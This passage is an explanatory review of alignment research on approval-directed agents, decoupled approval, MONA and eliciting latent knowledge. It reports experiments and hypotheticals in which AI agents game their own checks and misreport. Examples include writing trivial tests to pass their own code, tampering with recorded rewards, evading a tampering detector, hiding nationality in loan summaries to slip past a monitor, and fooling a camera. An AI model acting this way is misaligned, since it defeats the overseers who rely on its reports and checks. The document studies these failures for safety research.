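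Arthur also considers only the rating of its next action, not the total approval it will collect over time, so it has no reason to make Hugh easier to please later. If Bob were the judge, he would rate the first conspiracy theory −100 and doing nothing 10, so the sequence that turns him into a conspiracy theorist would never begin. Diana's case is less clear because she doesn't want encouragement to exercise while she is tired, but she might approve of it after a few hours' thought.

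### Ratings that Arthur can use

Hugh should give higher ratings to actions that he expects to have better consequences, but giving the best action 1 and everything else 0 can go badly wrong. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. Under this rule, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives.

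Hugh could avoid this by rating the action on what Arthur knew, so that crossing gets a high rating only if Arthur had good reason to think the bridge was safe. He could also make the ratings reflect how much is at stake, and Christiano suggests doing both. If Hugh gives −100 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for needless caution, driving gets an average rating of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, while staying put gets about 0.90.

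Christiano expected mistakes in such a design to be fairly harmless. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would do sloppy work, and someone would soon notice. A machine with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it, but Arthur would not, unless Hugh approved of hiding things. Christiano also thought that an approval-directed machine could correct flaws in its own design, since Hugh would approve of the corrections.

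The main drawback is limited ability. Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both itself and Hugh, so the quality of its decisions is limited by whichever of them is less able. In chess, it would play moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if it could see better ones.

Christiano proposed several ways to raise this limit. The imagined Hugh could have assistants, powerful computers or the benefit of hindsight. He could rate small internal steps, such as which branch of a chess game to examine next, and billions of sensible small steps might add up to play far better than his own. Arthur could also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor. Each of these proposals makes the imagined judge less like the real Hugh, and so harder to check against him.

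### Using a standard or predicting what it will say

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, pointed out in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) that Christiano's design resembles an older solution to a simpler problem. Suppose a designer puts a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, into one component of a machine and builds the rest to seek high scores from that component. The machine can then get high scores by editing the formula, which Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading.

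This problem is easy to solve. The machine scores each future it imagines with its current formula, so it gains nothing by editing the formula. Hibbard also relied on this solution.

The difference is between using a standard and predicting the result it will give. For example, an apprentice has to cut a board to 100 cm and has cut it to 98. If he wants the ruler to read 100, he can repaint the marks. If he instead measures the board with the ruler as it is now, the board is 2 cm too short, whatever he plans to do to the ruler later. The ruler is the same in both cases, but in the second he doesn't need a rule against repainting it, because repainting wouldn't help.

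In the hard problem of wireheading, a person judges the machine, and a machine that seeks his approval can get it by deceiving or manipulating him. A utility function that scores "how much the human likes the plan" doesn't help by itself, because the designer still has to define liking, and the machine can usually influence whatever the definition measures. Demski suggests that Christiano's agent applies the easy problem's solution to the hard one by evaluating plans according to the human's current judgment.

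Steven Byrnes, another researcher on AI safety, lays out the parallel in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026):

| Standard | Machine seeks a high score from it later | Machine judges plans by it now |
|---|---|---|
| Utility function | Edits the function | The current function gives the edit a low score |
| Human | Deceives or brainwashes the human | The present human gives the brainwashing a low score |

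The parallel is imperfect because a machine can contain its own utility function but not Hugh. To use Hugh as a standard, Arthur still has to predict what he would say. But it predicts what Hugh would say about a plan now, and nothing Arthur does to him tomorrow can change that answer. Arthur's prediction can be wrong, and it may be able to find plans that Hugh would now approve of by mistake.

### A learned stand-in for Hugh

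A person going about his day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. Byrnes estimates that a useful AI would need billions or trillions of ratings, so no team of human judges could supply them. The plans would also be expressed in the machine's own model of the world, which people may be unable to read. A learned model of Hugh therefore has to do the rating, and developers need to know what happens where it differs from him.

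Demski shows how such a difference can arise even without mistakes in the training examples. Suppose a system learns from labelled examples what counts as building a bridge. Like Hibbard's model-based agent, it applies the label to its model of the physical world, so a video of bridge-building played in front of its camera doesn't count.

Because people supplied the labels, the rule "whatever these people labelled as bridge-building" always fits the examples at least as well as the intended rule. More examples can't rule out this wrong rule, because every new label fits it too.

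The same ambiguity affects a model of Hugh. One model might learn what he would approve of after careful thought, and another might learn which number he enters on a rating form. If he has always entered his considered opinion, both models fit his record equally well, but they give different scores to an action that misleads him before he fills in the form.

Christiano discussed a version of Arthur that learns approval from ratings that Hugh may enter later. A clever enough Arthur would work out that "approval" means whatever Hugh eventually types. Christiano thought Arthur would still not try to manipulate Hugh, because it only picks the action with the highest expected rating at each step. But he added that the prediction depends on what Arthur expects to do, since its actions affect what Hugh does next. If an action can change its own rating before Hugh enters it, this version brings back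 some of the incentive that advance approval was meant to remove.

Christiano named other risks in learning from examples, including that someone other than Hugh might enter fraudulent ratings. Arthur's behaviour could change as soon as it expected such ratings. Christiano called the approach promising but would not have used it where the stakes were high.

Demski proposes that people also label invented cases, including imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling anything. Those cases could distinguish a bridge from whatever people happened to label as one. For Hugh, a similar case might be an action he would hate but never find out about. However, the machine would have to explain its hypotheses in terms people can understand, which Demski regards as a large problem in its own right.

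### Plans that Hugh doesn't understand

A perfect model of Hugh would share his ignorance. Byrnes gives the example of an AI inventing new nanotechnology that might consider "exploring metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase is deliberately made up, because present Hugh has no idea whether it describes a good plan.

Hugh could reject everything he doesn't understand. That would be safe, but it would make Arthur much less useful than a competing machine that plans ahead for itself. Demski lists this loss of competitiveness as one of the design's two main problems. The other is whether anyone can trust the learned model of Hugh.

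If Hugh instead gives unfamiliar plans the benefit of the doubt, he may approve of a harmful one. *MONA* (2025), which tests a training method based on advance approval, describes a judge who rewards a step towards cheating because he can't see what it is for. In the savings example, "mislead Hugh" got a low rating because the description was accurate and easy to understand. If the same action were described to him as a change to 40 accounting settings, he might rate it 8.

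Christiano's answer was to give Hugh more time and help, and to increase the abilities of judge and machine together. He later developed this into iterated amplification, a research programme in which people working with AI assistants train the next, more capable assistant. Byrnes doesn't expect any of the programme's algorithms to work very well. He thinks the idea of an approval-directed agent may still be worth saving, because people who take pride in their honesty seem to be guided in a similar way by someone they admire. He says he has no complete plan for building such an AI.

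### Searching for the best-looking plan

Errors in Hugh's ratings matter more as Arthur considers more options. Suppose that one plan in a million is a dud that Hugh would rate 10, and that he would rate no sound plan above 9. Arthur will choose a dud whenever its search includes one. The chance of this is about 0.1% if it considers 1,000 random plans, 63% if it considers a million, and over 99.99% if it considers ten million. The risk grows because picking the highest-rated of many plans favours those that Hugh overrates, even if his judgment gets no worse and Arthur doesn't try to fool him.

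Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, described an extreme case he called a siren world. He imagined a malicious superintelligence that designs possible futures for people to inspect and must faithfully carry out whichever one they approve. It would design a future that looked irresistible under every test the inspectors could think of, and hide terrible suffering at a level of detail they would never examine.

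The argument doesn't depend on a malicious designer, because a wide enough search for the future that looks best could find such a future if one is possible at all. Armstrong thought that a search would more often find "marketing worlds", which contain no deliberate trap but devote everything to impressing the inspector. He compares a world of independently happy people with a world of puppets controlled by a superintelligence. If an outsider measures happiness on a scale that the superintelligence knows, the puppets can score higher than the happy people, who don't spend all their time showing that they are happy.

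In this form of undetectable substitution, the judge approves of a fake plan before the event, and the plan may then unfold exactly as described.

Armstrong's remedy was to search less. People could accept the first future that seemed good enough, or choose among a limited number of realistic options. For instance, 25 yes-or-no decisions about real policies produce 2²⁵ possible futures, about 33.6 million, and a siren world is unlikely to be among so few. This works only if none of the decisions would switch on another machine that searches for whatever impresses the inspectors. Searching less also doesn't ensure that the chosen future is good in ways the inspectors failed to check.

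Armstrong was criticising a different proposal of Christiano's, which involved searching across entire futures. Arthur compares single actions, which reduces the danger considerably. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, Arthur rates 10 actions at a time, while a machine that compared complete plans would face 10²⁰.

The protection weakens if a single action can be complicated, such as writing a 200-word message. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰⁰ possible messages of that length. Nearly all are gibberish, but some might persuade Hugh of almost anything. Alex Turner, who argued that reward need not become a system's goal, thinks the problem should be fairly mild when there are few possible actions and serious when an action can be as complex as three paragraphs of English.

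In 2014, Christiano suggested a possible answer, which was that Arthur's internal steps could also depend on Hugh's approval, including the choice of which options to look for. Hugh would presumably disapprove of a search for actions that he would overrate, so Arthur wouldn't carry one out. This would remove deliberate attempts to exploit Hugh, but a search without that aim can still find an action he overrates by chance, as in the example above. Some steps also can't depend on approval, because a program must simply execute them to work out what Hugh would approve of. Christiano accepted this and expected simple learned rules to handle the lowest-level steps.

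Complete honesty wouldn't solve the problem either, according to Charlie Steiner, another writer on AI alignment. True statements in a well-chosen order can persuade people to accept bad plans. Selecting a machine for producing plans that people approve of is enough to cause this, even if the machine doesn't intend to manipulate anyone. Steiner compares the result to King Midas, who sincerely wanted everything he touched to turn to gold but hadn't considered that this would include his food.

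He also worries about indirect plans, such as "learn more about the world, then use this procedure to decide what to do". A judge might honestly approve of the procedure without realising that it would gradually lead away from everything the judge cares about.

Steiner argues that a plan can be bad even if people approve of it without being deceived, because approval is only one sign of what they value. Other signs are their behaviour, what they enjoy, how they reflect on their choices and what they approve of later. These signs usually agree to some extent, but a search that selects only for present approval can find plans on which they don't. He concedes that nobody in AI safety proposes to eliminate deception and then simply maximise approval, but he is arguing against the more common belief that things will go well as long as people have the final say.

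### Turner's objection and Demski's reply

All of this assumes the machine is trying to get high ratings. In a comment on Demski's work, Turner argued that both wireheading problems come from misunderstanding reinforcement learning, which need not produce a system that seeks reward. He thought developers should stop looking for a standard that is safe to maximise and instead work out which sequence of rewards would give a system good values of its own. He was confident that skilful RLHF could do this.

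Demski agreed that the definition of a reinforcement learner doesn't imply that it seeks control of its reward. He thought the problem was in the feedback. In the savings example, a system that cares about honesty and one that cares about Hugh's approval get the same reward whenever honesty pleases him. When a lie would please him more, the approval-seeking system gets more reward. Feedback based on his approval can therefore never favour the honest system, however many examples the developers collect.

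Turner replied that if a system comes to care about something else before it understands how training works, a motive to seek reward might get little reinforcement afterwards. Demski doubted this, though with low confidence. He suspected that large neural networks contain something like all the competing hypotheses from the start, so the order of the evidence matters little, but he said this might be truer of language models than of systems trained mainly by reinforcement. Turner thought the claim implied too much. A system that already cared about making diamonds could turn off its own learning when it discovered its training process, and no later reward would then change what it cared about.

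Neither of them had an experiment that could settle the question. Language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so Turner now thinks training is more likely to produce a system that pursues reward than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't. The results on OpenAI's o3, whose behaviour depended on what it believed about its grader, give some support to Demski's concern. Gwern has also argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post that asks for proofs or experiments.

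Even if Turner is right about ordinary training, Christiano's design is a special case, because Arthur is supposed to care about Hugh's ratings. Turner objects separately to making an agent care about ratings. He imagines a mother who can make her son care either about working hard or about doing what she would judge to be working hard. At first the two versions of the boy behave alike. Then the boy who cares about her judgment notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and rates plans involving the gym slightly higher. He starts spending time at the gym, but the discovery would give the boy who cares about working hard no reason to do the same.

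Turner thinks Arthur resembles the boy who cares about his mother's judgment. Asking present Hugh instead of future Hugh doesn't help, since the boy never manipulates his mother and only consults his model of her as she is. Turner recommends a machine that cares directly about the things Hugh values.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this replaces one risk with another. A machine that seeks high ratings may find plans that trick the judge, but one with its own values may value slightly different things than its developers intended. The boy, for example, might come to value difficult work for its own sake and take harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Shah thought that anyone who preferred Turner's approach had to compare the two dangers, and that Turner had mainly described the first.

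Turner's argument about training also implies that Arthur would be harder to build. If rewarding a system for one thing can leave it caring about another, then rewarding it for choosing actions that Hugh approves of may not produce an approval-directed agent. Christiano made the same point in 2014, when he wrote that a machine that maximised Hugh's reported approval in every test might not do so elsewhere.

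## Rewarding each step by a judgment made in advance

An approval-directed machine is usually trained on feedback given after it acts. By then, the action may already have affected the judge or the device that records the judge's rating. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have built and tested two training methods intended to solve this problem.

### Asking about an action the machine did not take

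The first, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), begins with a machine that, like Christiano's, looks only one step ahead and leaves the long-term consequences to the judge, so it gains nothing by preparing to tamper with later scores. But an action can still change the score the machine receives for that same action.

Suppose an office robot can tidy a desk or press a button that adds 10 to the next recorded score. The judge knows what the button does and disapproves of pressing it.

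| Action | Judge's rating | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the desk | 1 | 1 |
| Press the button | 0 | 10 |

Ordinary training uses the recorded score, so it reinforces pressing the button. If δ(s, a) is the judge's rating of action a in situation s, and c is the amount that the resulting situation adds to the record, training favours the action with the highest

δ(s, a) + expected c after a.

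The robot could instead describe each action to the judge and wait for his score before acting. Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical, because someone would have to answer before every step. Their alternative, decoupled approval, lets the robot act without waiting. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The robot observes the situation.
2. It draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the judge about the other.
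3. It receives the judge's score for the action it asked about, plus any distortion caused by the action it carried out.
4. It adjusts the probability of the action it asked about, in proportion to the score. The action it carried out gets no credit.

If k is the action it asked about and d is the recorded score, the update in the last step is

θ ← θ + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s).

θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy π, α sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction of change that makes k more likely.

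Suppose the robot currently presses the button 30% of the time. The button then adds 3 points on average to every score, whichever action the robot asked about. Tidying averages 4 and pressing averages 3, so tidying keeps its lead of one point. The lead would be the same if the robot pressed the button 90% of the time. More generally, the distortion contributes

E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

to the average update. The second factor is zero because probabilities must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. The distortion therefore cancels out, and the judge does not even have to know that the button exists.

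The proof assumes that the two actions are independent and that tampering adds the same amount to every score. Uesato and colleagues concede that the second assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for queries about themselves. Showing Bob conspiracy theories is an example, because it makes him rate conspiracy theories more highly.

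If pressing the button added 10 only to scores for pressing, a robot that pressed it 30% of the time would receive an average score of 3 for pressing and 1 for tidying, so training would favour pressing. If it pressed the button less than 10% of the time, tidying would still have the higher average. Decoupling might therefore protect a machine that rarely tampers, even when the assumption fails. Uesato and colleagues suspect that something like this is true but have not proved it.

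### Collecting apples in a simulated world

They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor that unlocked a room with a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

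The judge was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. It was not designed to penalise tampering. The learning algorithms were Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, and policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, as in the steps above.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |
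| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| One-step approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate presumably came from bumping into them. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate, but its return was about 1 point lower.

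Much of the improvement came from looking only one step ahead. Switching from ordinary training, a form of Q-learning, to one-step approval reduced tampering from 78% to 26%, and decoupling reduced it further, to 12%. The agent trained on one-step approval took opportunities to tamper without seeking them out. It gathered apples as intended until it happened to reach a block, threw the block to raise its score, and then returned to the apples.

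The tampering detector had caught all the tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but it failed against an agent that had. That agent learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector's automatic shutdown.

These results come from two training runs per method. The approval-based agents trained for roughly 100 million steps in each run, far more than people could rate. Decoupling may also make rating harder for people, because they have to judge actions whose results they will never see.

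### Leaving later rewards out of the objective

The second method, *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), extends short-sighted training and applies it to language models. Training optimizes only one step at a time, so any planning for the future has to come from the judge.

At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action aᵢ with the highest value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …].

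The first term is the immediate reward. The rest is the reward expected from all later steps, with γ determining how quickly it loses importance. MONA replaces everything after the first term with a judgment:

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the judge's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The judge must not base this forecast on what happened after the action.

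The aim is to prevent schemes that pay off only when two or more steps work together. For example, a model might write tests for a program and then write the program itself, earning points for passing its own tests. With invented scores, its choices could look like this:

| Tests it writes | Judge's score for the tests | Later score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
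| Trivial | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training compares total reward across steps, so it reinforces trivial tests, which make the next step easier. MONA reinforces thorough tests because it compares only the judge's ratings of the current step, 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.7 for trivial ones. This works as long as the judge considers trivial tests slightly less useful, even if he doesn't suspect that they are part of a scheme.

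*MONA* proves a corresponding result about incentives. Under ordinary training, an action can gain reward by influencing any later situation or score, but under MONA it can gain reward only through its immediate result and the judge's forecast. An action can still gain reward by misleading the judge about what will happen next.

If the judge scored trivial and comprehensive tests equally, MONA would give the model no reason to prefer either, and its choice would depend on its existing tendencies. Filan raised this problem in an interview with David Lindner, who worked on MONA. Lindner replied that the automated judge in their experiment was told to check only whether tests were correct, but probably also favoured more comprehensive ones, as a person would. He thought this was probably why training with MONA did not lead to trivial tests. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone.

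### Coding, loans and a blocked camera

The coding experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to write tests and programs. Another copy of the model scored the tests, and the programs earned points according to how many of those tests they passed. Both training methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's score affected what the model learned about writing tests.

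With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests. For a problem about removing repeated items from a list, it wrote tests that used an empty list and then a program that always returned an empty list. It scored highly on its own tests but poorly on a separate set of good ones. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the separate set. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training would have something to improve.

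The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The data were deliberately biased so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time.

The model given ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it warned that the same income left her very little to spare. Changing applicants' nationalities greatly reduced this model's score but did not affect the MONA model's.

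The MONA model scored roughly as high as possible without using nationality. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so being right 70% of the time gives an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, compared with 1 for using nationality perfectly. The lower score is worse only by the biased measure, since the designers wanted decisions that ignored nationality.

The researchers later found that one run had accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results were almost the same. The penalty therefore does not explain the hidden signals. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model less likely to mention nationality openly, so it learned to use nationality indirectly.

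The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes and collect 1 point for each. Each step subtracts 0.01 points and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so an agent that pushes in both boxes this way earns at least 1.5 points, while one that does the task as intended earns less than 1.

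Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from data that the original team had released:

| Behaviour | Ordinary training | MONA with an ideal judge |
|---|---|---|
| One box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Two boxes, by cheating | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Failure | 0.7% | 0.1% |

This confirms what the released data contain but is not a replication. Ordinary training also did not always lead to cheating. In a set of three runs that *MONA* describes, the model learned to cheat in only two.

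In another test, the researchers began with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA made it stop. This suggests that MONA does more than make an agent less likely to discover the trick, since this agent already knew it.

However, the judge in this experiment had an unusual advantage because the researchers calculated his forecasts from a policy that already did the task perfectly and pushed in only one box. If they had such a policy for a real task, they would have little need to train another.

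### How much performance does it cost?

A judge cannot reward a brilliant step whose value he doesn't see, and *MONA* gives AlphaGo's Move 37 as an example. In his conversation with Lindner, Filan questioned the example, because experts took the move seriously once they saw it, even though they would not have played it. He proposed training a Go program on the judgment of a strong amateur and measuring how far it could surpass that amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected this kind of training to produce systems well above human level, because he often recognises a good research proposal that he could not have come up with.

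A mathematical argument suggests that a machine trained this way will improve at least somewhat on the judge. Suppose he scores each action by how well the task would go if he took over immediately afterwards. His own next move is always among the options, so a machine that picks the highest-scoring action never does worse than he would, and may do better. *MONA* proves this for a perfectly trained machine, with performance measured by the reward the designers specified. If the judge's forecasts matched what the best possible policy would achieve, the machine would also be optimal by that measure.

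Developers could also recover some performance by training the agent to look a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, this helped the agent finish the task when the judge's forecasts contained random errors. But when the agent was trained to look far enough ahead, it again learned to block the camera. When the researchers changed the boxes so that it took two or three to block the camera, they could safely train the agent to look further ahead. However, a developer would rarely know how many steps an undiscovered scheme requires.

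The original team advised against using MONA for early 2025 systems. They thought developers could still notice and correct most cheating, and that the loss of performance was not yet worthwhile. They intended the method for later systems whose plans people could not reliably evaluate.

### A deception that fits into one step

MONA does not help if the model can cheat in a single step. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. Sycophancy is another example, because one flattering reply can win approval. Decoupled approval doesn't solve this problem either if the judge misunderstands the action he is asked about.

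Lindner argued that one-step cheating is easier to detect because the model has fewer ways to mislead people. That depends on how much counts as a step. A click on a website is fairly easy to judge, but a step that starts another program or hires a contractor can set off a long series of events. Developers can divide the work into smaller steps, but then the judge has more steps to evaluate and learns less about the whole plan from each one.

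The result about incentives concerns only what training rewards, so it does not rule out a model that has acquired some other goal and pursues it over many steps. A harmful scheme could also arise by accident if every step towards it looked useful. According to *MONA*, this is much less likely than a model finding such a scheme through training that rewards the final result.

### When the judge's forecast is wrong

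The method depends on the judge not rewarding the first step of a harmful scheme. Filan described an objection by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, about a machine that writes a book. The judge reads the first paragraph, imagines a finished book that sells well, and approves, not realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. The machine has earned approval for starting a long-term plan to mislead readers, even though its training rewards only one paragraph at a time.

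Knowing more about the future can make a judge less safe. The danger arises when he foresees that a strange first step will lead to a high score, but not that the machine will get the score dishonestly. For example, he might correctly predict that a new company structure will make large profits without realising that the profits will come from fraud. If he foresaw neither the score nor the dishonesty, he would have no reason to reward the step, and if he foresaw both, he could reject the plan.

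Lindner agreed that this could happen but doubted it would be common, because a person who imagines a plan in enough detail to predict its success will often notice what makes it succeed. He was more concerned about methods that predict results without explaining them, such as a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Some traders might notice nationality hidden in a loan summary and bet on a high score. The judge would see only the market's high prediction and would reward the summary without knowing the reason for it.

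### When results leak into the approval

A judge could improve his forecasts by testing what happens next, but this can bring back the incentive to cheat. In the loan application experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used that decision's score as the approval. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen copy responded to it. Each step was still rewarded only by its own approval, but that approval now depended on whether the whole scheme worked.

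*MONA* describes several ways to construct approval, which become less safe as they depend more on results:

- The judge considers whether the action would help if he had to finish the task himself.
- The judge estimates how useful the action will be if the machine continues, without seeing what it does.
- The judge relies on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team.
- The judge, or a frozen model, finishes the task in a simulation, and the result determines the approval.
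- The machine finishes the task itself, and the result determines the approval.

The last method creates much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. The first is among the safest but also the most restrictive, because the judge can only approve plans he could complete.

Judging each step in advance conflicts with the simulated hindsight of *RLHS*. Hindsight can expose a lie about a television within a single conversation, but in a longer task it can reward an early step for making a later deception succeed. *MONA* recommends keeping the judge's forecast independent of results and helping the judge deal with one-step deception in other ways.

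### Replacing the ideal judge with a learned one

Heath also tested Camera Dropbox with a judge that had to learn from examples. One simple model estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating. The agent's approval score was the difference between the two.

The best reported run produced no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal judge. An agent that can rarely push one box into a hole has little chance to cheat by pushing in two, so this is weak evidence that a learned judge is safe.

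Training was also very short, at 768 to 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Heath says that longer training might restore the agent's performance or bring back the cheating. The learned judge may also have been too inaccurate for the agent to learn any consistent behaviour, good or bad.

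## The stolen diamond that the camera still shows

When the agent in Camera Dropbox blocked the camera, its designers could tell, because they had built the grid and could inspect every square. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, considered what happens when people have only the camera. They were writing for the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that Christiano had founded. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery, and it chooses its actions in three steps:

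1. A predictor takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show.
2. A model of human judgment rates the predicted video.
3. A search finds the sequence with the best-rated video, and the AI carries it out.

This is a form of advance approval, but many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the judge has to rate them by the video. One sequence might lock a thief out, while another might let him take the diamond and leave a picture of the untouched vault in front of the camera. If the two videos are identical, the judge gives both sequences the same rating.

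More cameras would make tampering harder. Christiano and his co-authors recommend them but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable AI might fool all the cameras at once. They also don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

The predictor may offer a way to detect the theft. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond, it must have taken into account the picture in front of the lens. In that sense, it knows about the tampering. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives no formal definition of knowledge, but it counts it as a clear failure if a model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event and then denies that the event happened. If people could get the predictor's knowledge by asking "Is the diamond still in the room?", they could reject any plan for which the answer was no, even without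 understanding how the theft worked.

### Two reporters with the same training record

To get such answers, developers could add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. They could train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, such as a vault run by a much weaker AI, and hope it would stay honest in harder cases.

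However, at least two reporters would pass this training. One, the direct translator, finds out where the diamond is according to the predictor and puts that into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, which the direct translator would convert into categories people use, like "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag". Another, the human simulator, takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

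| What happens | Predicted video | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond on its stand | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a picture of the vault | Diamond on its stand | No | Yes |

Only cases like the first two can appear in the training data, because people can't label the third correctly. Both reporters therefore get perfect scores. If training happened to produce the human simulator, the AI would again be rewarded for fooling the camera, and the reporter would report that the diamond was still there.

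Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse by favoring the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 50 wrong because they missed something. The direct translator then agrees with 99.5% of the labels, while the human simulator can agree with all of them by making the same mistakes.

### Two attempts to rule out the simulator

Christiano and colleagues tested possible solutions on paper with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation can be unlikely, but it must be possible. They set this standard because a method that works on AI systems of human ability might fail with little warning soon after the systems surpass it. The method also must not cost much more than training the AI without it, or developers might not use it.

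One proposal was to have a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool another person who is watching. The operator then labels the case. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

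The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more diligent observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. Its answers match the operator's in every training case. But a very capable AI might use some fact about transistors that no human knows, and this reporter would then report that the diamond was safe.

Developers could give the operator AI assistants to help him understand more. According to the 2021 paper, even perfectly honest assistants might not be enough, because training a network to make predictions can be a more efficient way of acquiring knowledge than anything resembling science. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold may take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. If people have the resources to train only the first kind of model, some of its knowledge will remain inaccessible to them, and a simulator of the best-assisted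 human would still pass training.

A different proposal relies on the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor has to establish that the thief takes the diamond before it can calculate what the camera will show. The direct translator can answer at that point, while the human simulator has to wait for the video. If the thief puts up a screen that later rips, for example, the simulator cannot answer until the rip's visibility has been calculated. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for every calculation it needs, both the predictor's and its own, and expect training to favour the direct translator.

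The breaker responds with a more careful thief, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if he can do so unnoticed. Once he has tampered with the camera, the predictor can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will steal it. A dishonest reporter can answer yes as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It can therefore answer sooner than the direct translator, so the penalty favours it.

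In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited others to try. According to its *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge"), it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. One family of proposals assumed that an honest reporter's answers should change little when the world changes little. For example, ten thieves might each put a screen in front of the camera, the first taking one second and each of the others half as long as the one before. The tenth takes about two thousandths of a second, which falls between two frames of the video. A human simulator reports a theft for each of the first nine thieves but not for the tenth, while the direct translator reports a theft all ten times.

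This seems a good way to expose a simulator, but it requires a measure of how much the world has changed. The obvious measure, how much the predictor's internal state has changed, can be misleading. If the predictor describes the world in something like sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

These counterexamples show that the proposed methods don't prevent training from producing a human simulator, but not that real training would produce one. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%. Someone who expects AI systems to use roughly human concepts could reasonably think that the simple method of training on easy questions will work in practice.

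### Why more labels do not help

Demski's bridge example illustrates why so many fixes fail in the same way. The rule "whatever these people labelled as bridge-building" fits every label. *Stable Pointers to Value II* contrasts this with an easier problem, in which a machine might be satisfied with a television showing a bridge. People can put a television in front of the machine and label the scene "not a bridge", which works because the label disagrees with the machine's rule.

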